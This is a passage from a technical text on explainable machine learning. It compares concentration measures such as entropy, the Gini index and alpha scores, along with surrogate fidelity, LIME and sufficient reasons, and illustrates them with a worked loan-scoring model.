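Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define the complexity of an explanation as the entropy of its shares s1 to sp:

H = −Σ sj ln sj.

Entropy is zero when one predictor holds everything and reaches its maximum, ln p, when all the shares are equal. It is 1.07 for the variance shares of the example model, where the maximum is ln 5, or 1.61. Three other measures follow directly from it:

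- The entropy ratio, H / ln p, runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.66 here. Munoz and colleagues call it the spread ratio.
- The divergence from uniform, ln p − H, measures how far the shares are from being equal. It is 0.54 here. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and Munoz and colleagues call it spread divergence.
- The effective number of predictors, e to the power H, is how many equally important predictors would have the same entropy. It is 2.9 here.

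The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, offers another approach. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σ s(k) · (p − k + ½) / p,

where s(k) is the k-th smallest share. Equal shares give 0, and a single predictor that holds everything gives 1 − 1/p. The example model scores 0.55 out of a possible 0.8. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use the index to compare explanations of differently trained models. Their reason for wanting concentrated importance is that customers, data scientists and regulators would all like to hear the reason for a loan decision in simple terms, which is difficult if irrelevant predictors hold significant shares.

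Munoz and colleagues' alpha-feature importance is closest to a count of predictors. It is the smallest proportion of the predictors that together account for at least a share α of the importance, and they set α to 80%. In the example, x1 and x2 account for 87%, so two of the five predictors are enough and the score is 0.4.

These numbers all depend on how the analyst made the vector. The table below shows them for the example model's four vectors. Lower values mean more concentrated importance, except for the Gini index, where higher values mean more concentration.

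| Importance vector | Alpha score | Entropy ratio | Gini index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares of variance | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 2.9 |
| Permutation, squared error | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 3.3 |
| Shapley values of a single prediction | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 4.0 |
| Permutation, wrong decisions | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 4.4 |

The model is the same in every row, yet the number of predictors needed for 80% of the importance ranges from two to four. One reason is that contributions to the variance depend on squared effects. The effect of x1 on the score is three times that of x3, so x1 contributes nine times as much to the variance.

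Researchers still use entropy widely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies it to explanations of language models, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies it to tabular data. But *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that entropy, though convenient to compute, may not match how people think of complexity. Suppose one model has three equally important predictors, and another has one predictor with 80% of the importance and twenty more with 1% each. Both have an entropy of 1.10. Most people would probably find the second model easier to summarise, and the alpha score reflects this, because the second model needs only one predictor to reach 80% of the importance, while the first needs all three.

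Bhatt and colleagues measured the complexity of SHAP explanations for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 17 clinical measurements. The average was 2.33, equivalent to about ten equally important predictors. Combining the explanations of similar patients made the result less sensitive to small changes in the inputs but raised the complexity to 2.61. Averaging can easily raise complexity. For example, if one explanation puts all the importance on the first of two predictors and another puts it all on the second, both have a complexity of zero, but their average has the highest complexity possible for two predictors.

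A low entropy may reflect the explanation method more than the model. Bhatt and colleagues designed two algorithms that combine the results of several explanation methods to lower the entropy. For one image of a handwritten digit, the simplest single explanation had an entropy of 3.69, and the better algorithm reduced it to 3.21. That is a drop from about 40 effective pixels to 25, although the network and its prediction stayed the same.

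### When a large share does not settle the prediction

In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) define complexity as the number of predictors with nonzero importance. Because predictors that account for 80% of the importance may not reproduce 80% of the predictions, they also define effective complexity, which is based on the model's outputs. It is the smallest k for which holding the k most important predictors at their values, while the rest vary, keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance. Unlike a list of separate importance shares, this measure accounts for interactions between predictors.

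In the bank example, let the error be the chance that the decision changes. For an applicant with +1 on every predictor, fixing x1 leaves a one-in-eight chance of refusal, and fixing x1 and x2 leaves none, so the effective complexity at a tolerance of 10% is two. The refused applicant described earlier has +1 on x1 and x4 and −1 on the rest. For this applicant, x1 has the largest absolute Shapley value, but it counts in the applicant's favor. Fixing the four predictors with the largest absolute Shapley values still leaves a 50% chance of approval, so the effective complexity is five, even though the four predictors other than x1 are enough to guarantee refusal. Adding predictors in order of absolute importance can therefore make an explanation longer than necessary.

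### What a measure of concentration should do

Hurley and Rickard approached the choice of formula by listing the properties that a good one should have. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, were writing about signal processing, where a signal is sparse if a small number of coefficients contain most of its energy. They state six criteria in terms of wealth, four of which come from earlier work on economic inequality:

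- Robin Hood: taking from a rich person and giving to a poorer one lowers the score, provided that they don't swap places.
- Scaling: multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor leaves the score unchanged.
- Rising Tide: giving everyone the same extra amount lowers the score, unless all were equal to begin with.
- Cloning: merging the population with an identical copy of itself leaves the score unchanged.
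- Bill Gates: once one person is rich enough, making that person richer raises the score.
- Babies: adding people with no wealth raises the score.

Of the fifteen measures Hurley and Rickard tested, only the Gini index meets all six criteria. The count of zero coefficients meets only Scaling and Babies. It fails Robin Hood because moving importance between two predictors that both have some doesn't change the count. The comparison includes three entropy formulas, all different from Bhatt and colleagues'. One meets only Robin Hood and Rising Tide, and the other two, which are based on Shannon entropy, fail all six. Entropy computed from shares meets Robin Hood, Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates if lower entropy counts as a higher score. It fails Babies because adding unused predictors doesn't change it. The divergence from uniform, which Hurley and Rickard did not test, also meets all six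 criteria, so the Gini index is not the only measure that does.

The six criteria probably do not all suit explanations. Cloning the example model's vector gives ten predictors, with each share halved and appearing twice. The Gini index stays at 0.55 and the alpha score at 0.4, but a person has to read four predictors instead of two to cover 80% of the importance. The effective number doubles from 2.9 to 5.8, which better reflects the extra reading. Babies is even less suitable, since it requires a model to score better when someone adds predictors the model does not use. Hurley and Rickard proved that any measure meeting Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must also meet Babies, so anyone who objects to Babies has to give up one of the other three, and for explanations Cloning is the obvious choice.

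### Copied, correlated and unused predictors

Both problems arise in ordinary data. Suppose the bank's table contains x1 twice under different names. The two copies carry the same information, so their Shapley shares of variance are equal, at 0.3 each. Or suppose the table contains five columns that the model ignores. The predictions are the same in all three cases below.

| Data for the example model | Predictors for 80% | Alpha score | Entropy ratio | Gini index | Effective number |
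|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 2.9 |
| With a copy of x1 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 4.4 |
| With five unused predictors | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 2.9 |

Adding a copy of a predictor makes a model look less interpretable on every measure. Adding predictors that the model doesn't use improves the alpha score, the entropy ratio and the Gini index, but doesn't affect the effective number or the count of predictors behind the alpha score. If a model has five predictors, a developer could halve its alpha score by adding five columns of random numbers that the model ignores. Reporting the count ("two predictors") instead of the percentage ("40% of the predictors") prevents this, but doesn't solve the problem of copies.

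Permutation handles copies differently. If training spreads the weight evenly, the model uses 1.5 times x1 plus 1.5 times the copy, and shuffling one leaves the other intact. Shuffling each separately raises the squared error by 4.5, for a sum of 9, compared with 18 for x1 without the copy. Shuffling x2 still adds 8, so x2 becomes the most important predictor. Reaching 80% of the total importance now takes four of the six predictors.

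A copy of a predictor can also make the importance look more concentrated. The model 13x1 − 10x6 + 2x2 + x3 + x4·x5, where x6 is a copy of x1, makes the same predictions as the original. But shuffling x1 or x6 alone breaks the cancellation between their two large terms, and the error rises by 338 or 200, respectively. Together, x1 and x6 then account for 97% of the importance, and the entropy ratio falls to 0.44. The same thing may have happened in Munoz and colleagues' linear regression for Parkinson's disease. It relied mainly on two voice measurements, jitter RAP and jitter DDP, and DDP is by definition three times RAP. They described this model as having the highest degree of explainability, but some of its concentration probably comes from this duplication.

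Correlated predictors cause weaker versions of the same problems. Teaching slides from Umeå University (2024) note that determining importance is not straightforward even in a linear regression if the variables are not independent. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe a choice between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". Suppose a model uses income but not a column that closely tracks income. An explanation true to the model varies each predictor independently and gives that column no importance. An explanation true to the data lets the predictors vary together, as they do among real applicants, and gives the column some importance. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender relies on a stand-in for ethnicity may need both.

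### Scores of trained models

Munoz and colleagues published alpha scores for several models in two versions of their paper, dated January and November 2024. Most of the scores come from permutation importance. The US-Crime data, used to predict crime rates in communities, appear only in the November version. The counts in brackets follow from the scores and are not in the paper.

| Data and version | Linear or logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
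|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, January | 0.053 (1 of 19) | 0.158 (3) | 0.053 (1) | not tested |
| Adult, January | 0.173 (17 of 98) | 0.173 (17) | 0.051 (5) | not tested |
| Adult, November | 0.125 (3 of 24) | 0.125 (3) | 0.083 (2) | 0.208 (5) |
| US-Crime, November | 0.158 (16 of 101) | 0.089 (9) | 0.129 (13) | 0.485 (49) |

On the Adult data, boosting has a better score than logistic regression in both versions, although logistic regression is the textbook example of an interpretable model. In the January version, boosting was also more accurate, at 87.5% against 85.8%. On US-Crime, both the forest and boosting have better scores than linear regression. The neural network has the worst score on both datasets and needs almost half of the US-Crime predictors.

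How the models use predictors helps explain these results. A tree picks one predictor for each split, so a strong predictor can crowd out weaker ones that carry similar information, whereas a regression without a penalty gives every predictor some weight. The alpha score measures how many predictors an explanation has to include, not how hard it is to describe what each one does. Logistic regression describes each predictor's effect with one coefficient, while Munoz and colleagues' grading of the curves showed that the effect of age in the boosting model changes direction as age increases.

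The other January measures of concentration are consistent with the alpha scores on the Adult data. The entropy ratio was 0.72 for both logistic regression and the forest (about 27 effective predictors each) and 0.49 for boosting (about 10).

Some of these metrics are used in practice, but their definitions vary. The OECD lists alpha-feature importance in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but states that it does not vet the entries. Three of the paper's four authors work at Holistic AI, whose software includes the metrics. The company's guide, *Spread Metrics*, defines the alpha score as the proportion of predictors whose individual importance is at least α. With α at 80%, the example model would score 0 by this definition instead of 0.4. The software's technical reference, *holisticai.explainability.metrics*, keeps the paper's definition. "Spread divergence" also has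 two meanings. In the paper, a high value means that importance is concentrated, but the software inverts a related distance, so a high value means that importance is spread out. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing which formula produced them.

### Why the Adult scores changed

Between January and November, boosting's score on the Adult dataset worsened from 0.051 to 0.083, while the scores of the forest and logistic regression improved from 0.173 to 0.125. The dataset has 14 predictors, but none of these scores is a multiple of 1/14, so Munoz and colleagues must have computed them over more than 14 columns.

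The number of predictor columns, p, can be worked out from the January tables. The entropy ratio is H / ln p and the divergence is ln p − H, so dividing the divergence by one minus the ratio gives ln p. For logistic regression, this is 1.270 / 0.277, or 4.58, so p is 98. The January scores also fit 98 columns, since 17/98 is 0.173 and 5/98 is 0.051. The November scores are all multiples of 1/24, so the later version probably used 24 columns. Both totals suggest that the researchers split predictors such as occupation into yes-or-no columns, one per category. A Holistic AI tutorial prepares the same dataset this way, and the November version has a separate column for a master's degree.

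The encoding therefore differed, but the change in the total number of columns cannot by itself explain the gap in scores. If boosting had still needed five columns, its score would have risen to 5/24, or 0.208, and the forest's 17 columns would have given 0.708. The number of columns needed also fell, from 5 to 2 for boosting and from 17 to 3 for the other two. Merging categories could have caused this by concentrating importance that had been spread over many occupation columns into a few. The effect would be largest for the models whose importance was most widely spread, which fits the direction of the changes. But Munoz and colleagues may also have retrained the models with different settings, and the two causes cannot be separated using the published scores.

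Permutation causes another problem when a predictor occupies several columns. Shuffling the "married" column alone creates people who are both married and divorced, or neither, while the other columns still hold part of the missing information. Shuffling all the columns of each original predictor together would avoid this and give a score over 14 predictors that does not depend on how finely the researcher split the categories.

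### Whether the same short list holds for everyone

A short list of important predictors for the whole dataset is less useful if different predictors matter for the people the model rejects. Munoz and colleagues divide the cases by predicted class, or by output quartile when the output is a number, and compute the importance vector for each group. They then compare the group's k most important predictors with those for the whole dataset. Position parity is the proportion of places on the two lists that hold the same predictor. Rank alignment is the proportion of predictors that appear on both lists, regardless of order. They average each measure over the groups and over every k from 1 to the number of predictors.

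Two unrelated rankings score about 0.5 on average for rank alignment, partly because the two lists always match when k equals the number of predictors. In the January version, the Adult scores for rank alignment were 0.83 for logistic regression, 0.87 for the forest and 0.91 for boosting. Position parity was far lower, at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.18. Many of the 98 columns must have had almost no importance, so their order was largely due to chance, which lowers position parity even if the top of the list is stable. On the Parkinson's data, linear regression scored 0.76 for position parity and boosting 0.44. In the November version, boosting had the best alpha score on the Adult data but the lowest rank alignment, so its list was the shortest and varied most between groups.

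Other metrics compare individual cases. To compute data stability, Munoz and colleagues take the entropy ratio of each case's importance vector and then measure how evenly those ratios are distributed over the cases. They define 1 as perfectly stable, but their tables give 0 as the reference value, and they treat small values as stable when discussing the results. The November version has the same problem with rank consistency, which compares the ranking of predictors from case to case. A higher value is defined as more consistent, yet the reference value is again 0. Until the researchers settle whether high or low scores are better, these scores cannot show which model is more stable. The text and the tables also disagree in places. For linear regression on the Parkinson's data, the text gives a data stability of 0.66 and the table gives 0.066. The figures in this section come from the tables.

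Data stability also ignores which predictors are important. If a model bases one decision 90% on income and the next 90% on existing debt, the importance is equally concentrated in both cases and the score is perfect, although the two applicants need different explanations. Comparing rankings would reveal this difference, but applicants with the same ranking can also need different explanations. In the example model, the absolute Shapley values are the same for all 32 applicants, so their rankings are identical. Yet x1 and x2 are enough to determine one applicant's approval, while another's refusal depends on the four predictors other than x1.

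## How much of the output a few predictors reproduce

Researchers can measure how well the top predictors alone reproduce the model's outputs, which an importance share does not measure. They can calculate how much of the output's variance a subset of predictors explains, or build a simpler model from the subset and compare its outputs with the original's. For the example model, f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4·x5, the two approaches give quite different results.

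### The share of variance a subset explains

Suppose someone knows an applicant's values for the predictors in a set S and has to guess the score. The guess with the smallest mean squared error is the average score of all applicants who share those values, written E[f | xS]. The closed Sobol index is the share of the score's variance that this guess accounts for:

closed index of S = Var(E[f | xS]) / Var(f).

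This is v(S), the function used to compute the Shapley shares of variance, divided by the total variance. In the example model, it is 60% for x1, 87% for x1 and x2, and 93% for the first three predictors. It stays at 93% when x4 is added and reaches 100% only when x5 is also added.

*Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) pairs the closed index with an upper index, which also counts interactions between the predictors in S and those outside it. For x4, the closed index is 0 and the upper index is 1/15. A large closed index shows that a set is important, but an analyst can safely drop a set only if its upper index is small. The variance lost by keeping only S is exactly the upper index of the predictors left out.

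The analyst can estimate the closed index of a black box by running it on pairs of cases. When the predictors are independent, the analyst can draw two applicants at random, copy the first one's values for S to the second, and compute both scores. Over many pairs, the covariance of the two scores approaches the variance that S explains. When S consists of x1 and x2, the covariance approaches 13, out of a total variance of 15.

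### Effective dimension

The effective dimension is the number of predictors needed to account for a chosen share of the variance. Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen (1997) introduced the idea in *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension*. They asked why quasi-Monte Carlo, which computes averages from evenly spread points instead of random ones, worked so well on financial problems with as many as 360 variables, when in theory its advantage might not appear in so many dimensions. They concluded that the functions had a much lower effective dimension.

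Owen gives two versions of the definition, usually with a threshold of 99% of the variance. In the truncation sense, the effective dimension is the smallest s for which the first s variables explain that share. In the superposition sense, it is the smallest s for which the terms with at most s variables each together explain that share. The example model has a truncation dimension of five at 99% and three at 90%. Its superposition dimension is two at 99%, because no term contains more than two predictors. A sum of a hundred curves, each in a different predictor, would have a superposition dimension of one, so only the truncation version counts the predictors an explanation must include. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) uses both versions to describe the structure of trained models.

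*Tensor Approximation of Advanced Metrics for Sensitivity Analysis* (2017) points out that the truncation dimension depends on the order of the variables. If the example's predictors are listed from x5 to x1, the first four explain only 40% of the variance. With the best order, the truncation dimension equals k(ε), where ε is the share of variance the user is willing to lose, but finding that order can take a long search.

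Caflisch and his co-authors also showed that rewriting a problem in different variables can lower its effective dimension. They used a Brownian bridge, which draws the end of a random path first and fills in the points between, so that the first few variables determine the path's overall shape. A low effective dimension may therefore come from how someone defined the variables, as with the bank's ready-made "credit rating".

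### Fitting a simpler model to the outputs

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a black box to explain it. The analyst runs the black box on a set of cases, trains a small decision tree or a short linear model to predict its outputs, and reports the surrogate's size and fidelity. When the outputs are classes, fidelity is often the share of cases in which the two models agree.

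The table compares three measures of the best possible surrogate for the example model: the share of the score's variance it explains, its agreement with the model on the loan decision, and its AUC. The AUC is the probability that the surrogate ranks a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen refused one, with ties counting as half.

| Predictors used | Variance of the score | Agreement on the decision | AUC for the decision |
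|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 60% | 87.5% | 0.875 |
| x1, x2 | 87% | 87.5% | 0.938 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 93% | 87.5% | 0.969 |
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | 93% | 87.5% | 0.969 |
| All five | 100% | 100% | 1.000 |

A surrogate that approves everyone with x1 = +1 agrees with the model for 28 of the 32 applicants. Adding x2 doesn't improve agreement. When x1 is +1, learning that x2 is −1 lowers the expected score from 3 to 1 and the chance of approval from 87.5% to 75%, but approval is still the best guess. The variance and AUC measures improve when the estimate becomes more precise, whereas agreement changes only when new information reverses the guess. No set of four predictors agrees with the model more often than x1 alone. For the decision, k is therefore one at a tolerance of 12.5% and five at any lower tolerance.

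Munoz and colleagues use decision trees with three levels of questions as surrogates. Such a tree has at most eight leaves and seven predictors, and no more than three predictors on any path. The November version of their paper gives these fidelity scores:

| Data | Linear or logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.895 | 0.856 | 0.876 | 0.865 |
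| US-Crime | 0.674 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 0.480 |

The Adult scores are less impressive than they look, because a surrogate that predicted the lower income for everyone would agree with the four models about 79% of the time. About a quarter of the people in the data earn more than $50,000, and the models' accuracy and F1 scores imply that each model predicts this higher income for about a fifth of people. The lists of predictors are also unstable. When Munoz and colleagues refitted the trees to resampled data, the average overlap with the original tree's predictors was between 19% and 32%.

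The two rows use different scales. For US-Crime, where the output is a number, fidelity is one minus the average relative error. The relative error is the difference between the model's output and the tree's, divided by the larger of the two. If the model predicts 0.04 and the tree 0.02, the relative error is 50%, but if they predict 0.52 and 0.50, it is about 4%. *ExplainReduce* (2025) instead defines fidelity as a loss, so lower is better.

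Linear regression scores lower on US-Crime than boosting or the forest, though a person can read its coefficients directly. The surrogate is a tree with eight leaves, so it can produce only eight different values and follows a steady slope badly. This is a more likely reason for the low score than the linear model's simplicity, which is the explanation Munoz and colleagues give. A model that is easy to explain in another way may therefore score low because the surrogate has the wrong form.

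### Fidelity at different sizes

A fidelity-size curve shows how fidelity changes as a surrogate uses more predictors, which a single score cannot show. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) plots such curves for classifiers that can assign several labels to the same case, such as several moods to a piece of music. On the music data, tree surrogates reached an AUC of 0.858 with about three predictors per label but only 0.764 with about 20. On yeast gene data, the AUC peaked at 0.828 with about six and fell to 0.741 with about 50.

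A bigger surrogate can fit its training cases more closely and still do worse on new ones, because it learns chance patterns in the sample. The peak suggests how many predictors the data can support. The curve for White's own method, a linear surrogate called FLEX, kept rising, and he concludes that users need not worry about choosing the right size. But he scored FLEX on the cases he had fitted it to and the trees on new cases, so the rising curve is weak evidence that FLEX avoids overfitting.

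### LIME and local surrogates

A surrogate can also imitate the model around a single case. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced with an explicit limit K on the number of predictors. It chooses the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L is the squared error of g, weighted by π so that similar cases count more, and Ω is infinite if g uses more than K predictors and zero otherwise.

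To explain how a model classified a text, LIME makes copies of the text with random words removed and runs the model on each copy. It gives more weight to copies that are more similar to the original, selects K words with the lasso, and fits a coefficient for each word by least squares. For images, it greys out patches instead of removing words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on book and DVD reviews, using logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words for any review. With K, the number of words in an explanation, set to 10, LIME found over 90% of those words on average. This shows that LIME can identify the right predictors when K matches the maximum number the model uses, but not how well ten words would reproduce the output of a model that uses hundreds.

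"Why Should I Trust You?" warns that a faithful explanation may not exist if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the case being explained, and suggests showing users an estimate of how faithful the explanation is. The choice of predictors can also prevent a faithful explanation. For example, a list of image patches can't explain why a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture.

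The surrogate's weights also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose the method creates copies of the refused applicant with +1 on x1 and x4 and −1 on the rest by flipping each predictor with a probability of 10%. The best linear surrogate gives x1, x2 and x3 their usual weights of 3, 2 and 1, and gives x4 and x5 weights of −0.8 and 0.8. At a probability of 50%, the copies cover all applicants evenly and the weights of x4 and x5 fall to zero. A narrow neighbourhood therefore reveals an interaction that a global linear surrogate misses. But Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that LIME's surrogate can break down when the neighbourhood is too small.

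With K = 2, the surrogate keeps x1 and x2. At a flipping probability of 10%, it gives this applicant a score of −0.44, so it correctly predicts a refusal. But x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes −2, which together favor approval, so these two predictors do not explain the refusal. It comes from the surrogate's constant term, which reflects the typical values of the other three predictors near this applicant.

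Local fidelity also tends to fall as the black box becomes more complex. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that linear surrogates quickly become unfaithful as a neural network gains layers, and that ordinary trees no longer approximate the network well after two or three layers. Trees with gradual instead of sharp splits were more faithful.

### Turning an explanation into a predictor

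Surrogates show what a simple model could reproduce, but not how much of a model's behaviour an existing explanation conveys. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure this by using the explanation itself to make predictions. If the explanation correctly describes how a model uses its predictors, it should be possible to rebuild the model's outputs from it.

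One test rebuilds the black box's predictions from an explanation that has one curve per predictor. The rebuilt prediction for a new case is the sum of the curves' values for that case, plus a constant. Nothing else is fitted, so a flexible learner cannot make up for a bad explanation. The score is R², the share of the variance in the black box's outputs that the rebuilt predictions account for on new cases. It is negative if they do worse than always predicting the average output.

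Partial dependence and accumulated local effects produce curves. SHAP and LIME instead produce each predictor's contribution for each case, so Selbæk and Hammer plotted each predictor's contributions against its values, divided the values into 20 bins, and joined the bin averages into a curve. They applied all four methods to random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines on 13 real datasets and 9 simulated ones.

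| Method | R² | R² with shuffled curves | R² with refitted weights | AUC for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

The table gives averages for the real data. Shuffling the values along each curve keeps the sizes of the effects but breaks their link to the predictor's values. Every score then fell below zero, so the metric depends on what the explanation contains. Selbæk and Hammer also binned the black box's own predictions in the same way, without any explanation. With refitted weights, this control scored 0.781, below SHAP, partial dependence and accumulated local effects but not below LIME, so the binning probably does not explain SHAP's lead. LIME improves most when least squares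 rescales its curves, because its local models shrink their coefficients and understate the effects.

For independent predictors, Selbæk and Hammer prove that the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible summary without interactions. In the example model, its R² is 14/15, or 0.93, and the remaining 1/15 is the interaction strength. Consistent with this proof, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence in all five simulated designs with independent predictors, by an average of 0.005. On the real datasets, where predictors are correlated, SHAP did better on 12 of 13.

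The proof also gives a check for dependence between predictors that takes little computation. When the predictors are independent, refitting the weights of the partial dependence curves should not help. In the simulations with independent predictors, refitting changed the R² of boosting, the neural network and the support vector machine by no more than 0.4%. At a correlation of 0.85, it raised the R² by 59% for the neural network but only 4% for the forest. The check can therefore detect dependence, but it does not measure its strength on a scale common to all models.

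Selbæk and Hammer also compared the rebuilt predictions with the true outcomes on the classification datasets. The average AUC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for an interpretable additive model (a sum of smooth curves trained directly on the outcomes), and 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP. They see this as some support for combining a black box with explanations, since the user keeps the extra accuracy and learns almost as much as from the additive model. But the explanation leaves out the interactions, which they say account for the gap between the rebuilt predictor and the black box. The black box's extra accuracy therefore comes from a part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, whereas the additive model's curves describe it completely.

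The study also tested metrics by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether each metric gave the original a better score. Selbæk and Hammer's metric did so 96.7% of the time and faithfulness correlation, an established metric, 98.0%, but the difference is not statistically clear. Entropy did so only 32.4% of the time and the Gini index 34.6%, because random noise inflates the importance of some predictors and makes the explanation look more concentrated. The test may favor Selbæk and Hammer's metric, since it damages the curves from which they build their predictions, but it clearly shows that a concentrated explanation can be wrong.

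An explanation that spread its content over forty predictors could score well and still be too hard to understand to be useful in practice. The paper that introduces the metric acknowledges this and recommends using it alongside measures of complexity. An analyst could also keep only the few strongest curves and report the score for each number of curves. The metric gives no credit for explaining interactions. *Achieving Interpretable Machine Learning by Functional Decomposition of Black-Box Models* (Köhler, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) includes interactions in its surrogate but has the separate curves capture as much of the model's behaviour as possible.

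Selbæk and Hammer excluded one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly for the support vector machine trained on it that the result dominated the averages. They concede that it was also the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

### High averages and wrong cases

A surrogate can have high average fidelity and still be wrong about the cases that matter most. If a model flags 1% of payments as fraud, a surrogate that never flags any has a fidelity of 99%. In the loan example, the surrogate based on x1 mispredicts the model's decision for four applicants, including the refused applicant discussed above. It predicts approval for that applicant, so it cannot explain the refusal.

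In White's results on the yeast data, FLEX had an AUC of 0.964 when it used all the predictors. But its precision for three rare labels was between 0.11 and 0.27, so in 73% to 89% of the cases where FLEX assigned one of these labels, the black box had not. AUC measures only how well the surrogate ranks the cases, so a surrogate with a high AUC can still assign a label far too often.

A surrogate may also lose the part of a model's behaviour that justifies using a black box. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports that some linear surrogates fitted to neural networks had high fidelity but did not recover the networks' advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. If a network is only slightly better than a linear model, that advantage makes up a small part of its output, so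 losing it has little effect on average fidelity.

Reporting fidelity in more detail would help. *ReasonX* (2026) gives the fidelity at each leaf of a surrogate tree, the estimated probability that the black box makes the same prediction there. For a tree that uses x1 and x2, agreement is 100% when the two have the same sign and 75% when they differ. Adding x3 makes agreement 100% for three quarters of applicants and 50% for the rest. The average stays at 87.5%, but the additional predictors show which applicants the surrogate is reliable for. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting coverage, the share of cases in which a local surrogate fits acceptably, and marking regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

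A stricter test requires the surrogate to match the model on every input. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), any random forest or boosted ensemble can be converted into a single tree that always gives the same output. This removes the risk of a misleading average, but even for the small loan model, such a tree needs all five predictors.

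### What replaces the omitted predictors

A black box needs a value for every input, so testing a subset on the model itself means putting something in place of the predictors left out. Suppose an analyst keeps only x1. The agreement with the original decisions depends on the replacement:

| Values used for x2 to x5 | Agreement |
|---|---|
| +1 for all four | 50% |
| Values of one randomly chosen applicant | 78% |
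| −1 for all four | 87.5% |
| Score averaged over all applicants' values | 87.5% |

If the other four predictors are all set to +1, the score is 3x1 + 4, which is always positive, so the model approves everyone and x1 appears to contain no information about the decision. Greying out parts of an image, as LIME does, carries the same risk, because the model may respond to grey too.

The choice should matter less for unimportant predictors, which an analyst can fix at any value in their range, according to *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015). But this holds only if "unimportant" means having a very small upper index. For example, fixing x3 at +1 gives a mean squared error of 2, twice the error from averaging over x3.

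When predictors are correlated, the analyst must again choose between being true to the data and being true to the model. Suppose x2 always has the same value as x1. An analyst who averages only over real applicants with a given x1 gets 5x1, because x1 also reveals x2, and this explains 93% of the variance. An analyst who draws x2 independently of x1 gets 3x1, which explains 78%. The second calculation, like partial dependence, includes applicants who cannot exist. *midr* explains that SHAP's original definition uses the first kind of average, but the software often uses the second because the first is hard to estimate from data. Anyone reporting a fidelity score for a subset of correlated predictors therefore needs to state which average they used.

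## The smallest set of predictors that fixes one prediction

A surrogate with high average fidelity can still disagree with the model about the applicant who asked for an explanation. A sufficient reason rules this out because it is a set of predictors whose values guarantee the model's prediction for that applicant, whatever values the other predictors take. The term comes from Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). Many researchers say "abductive explanation" instead.

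### Minimal and minimum reasons

The full list of predictors is always a sufficient reason, but not a helpful one, so researchers look for shorter sets. A sufficient reason is minimal if, after dropping any one of its predictors, the rest no longer fix the prediction. It is minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer predictors. Every minimum reason is also minimal, but a minimal reason can have many more predictors than a minimum one.

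In the example model, f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4·x5, an applicant with +1 on all five predictors has a score of 7 and four minimal reasons for approval:

| Predictors held at +1 | Lowest score the others can produce | Size |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 3 | 2 (minimum) |
| x1, x3 | 1 | 2 (minimum) |
| x1, x4, x5 | 1 | 3 |
| x2, x3, x4, x5 | 1 | 4 |

The shortest explanation is therefore not unique. A bank that reports x1 and x2 could just as correctly have reported x1 and x3, which matters wherever the law requires lenders to list their reasons. The four-predictor reason leaves out x1, the most important predictor in the model, so an auditor who saw only this reason might wrongly conclude that x1 has no effect on the decision.

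Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, call an outcome over-determined when several independent causes would each have been enough to produce it. Their example is a road accident victim with both a catastrophic head injury and a ruptured aorta. The loan approval is a milder case because its reasons overlap, but no single change would reverse it either. Reversing it would take −1 on x1 and at least one other predictor, or on x2, x3 and either x4 or x5. A set of predictors whose values can be changed to reverse the prediction is a contrastive reason.

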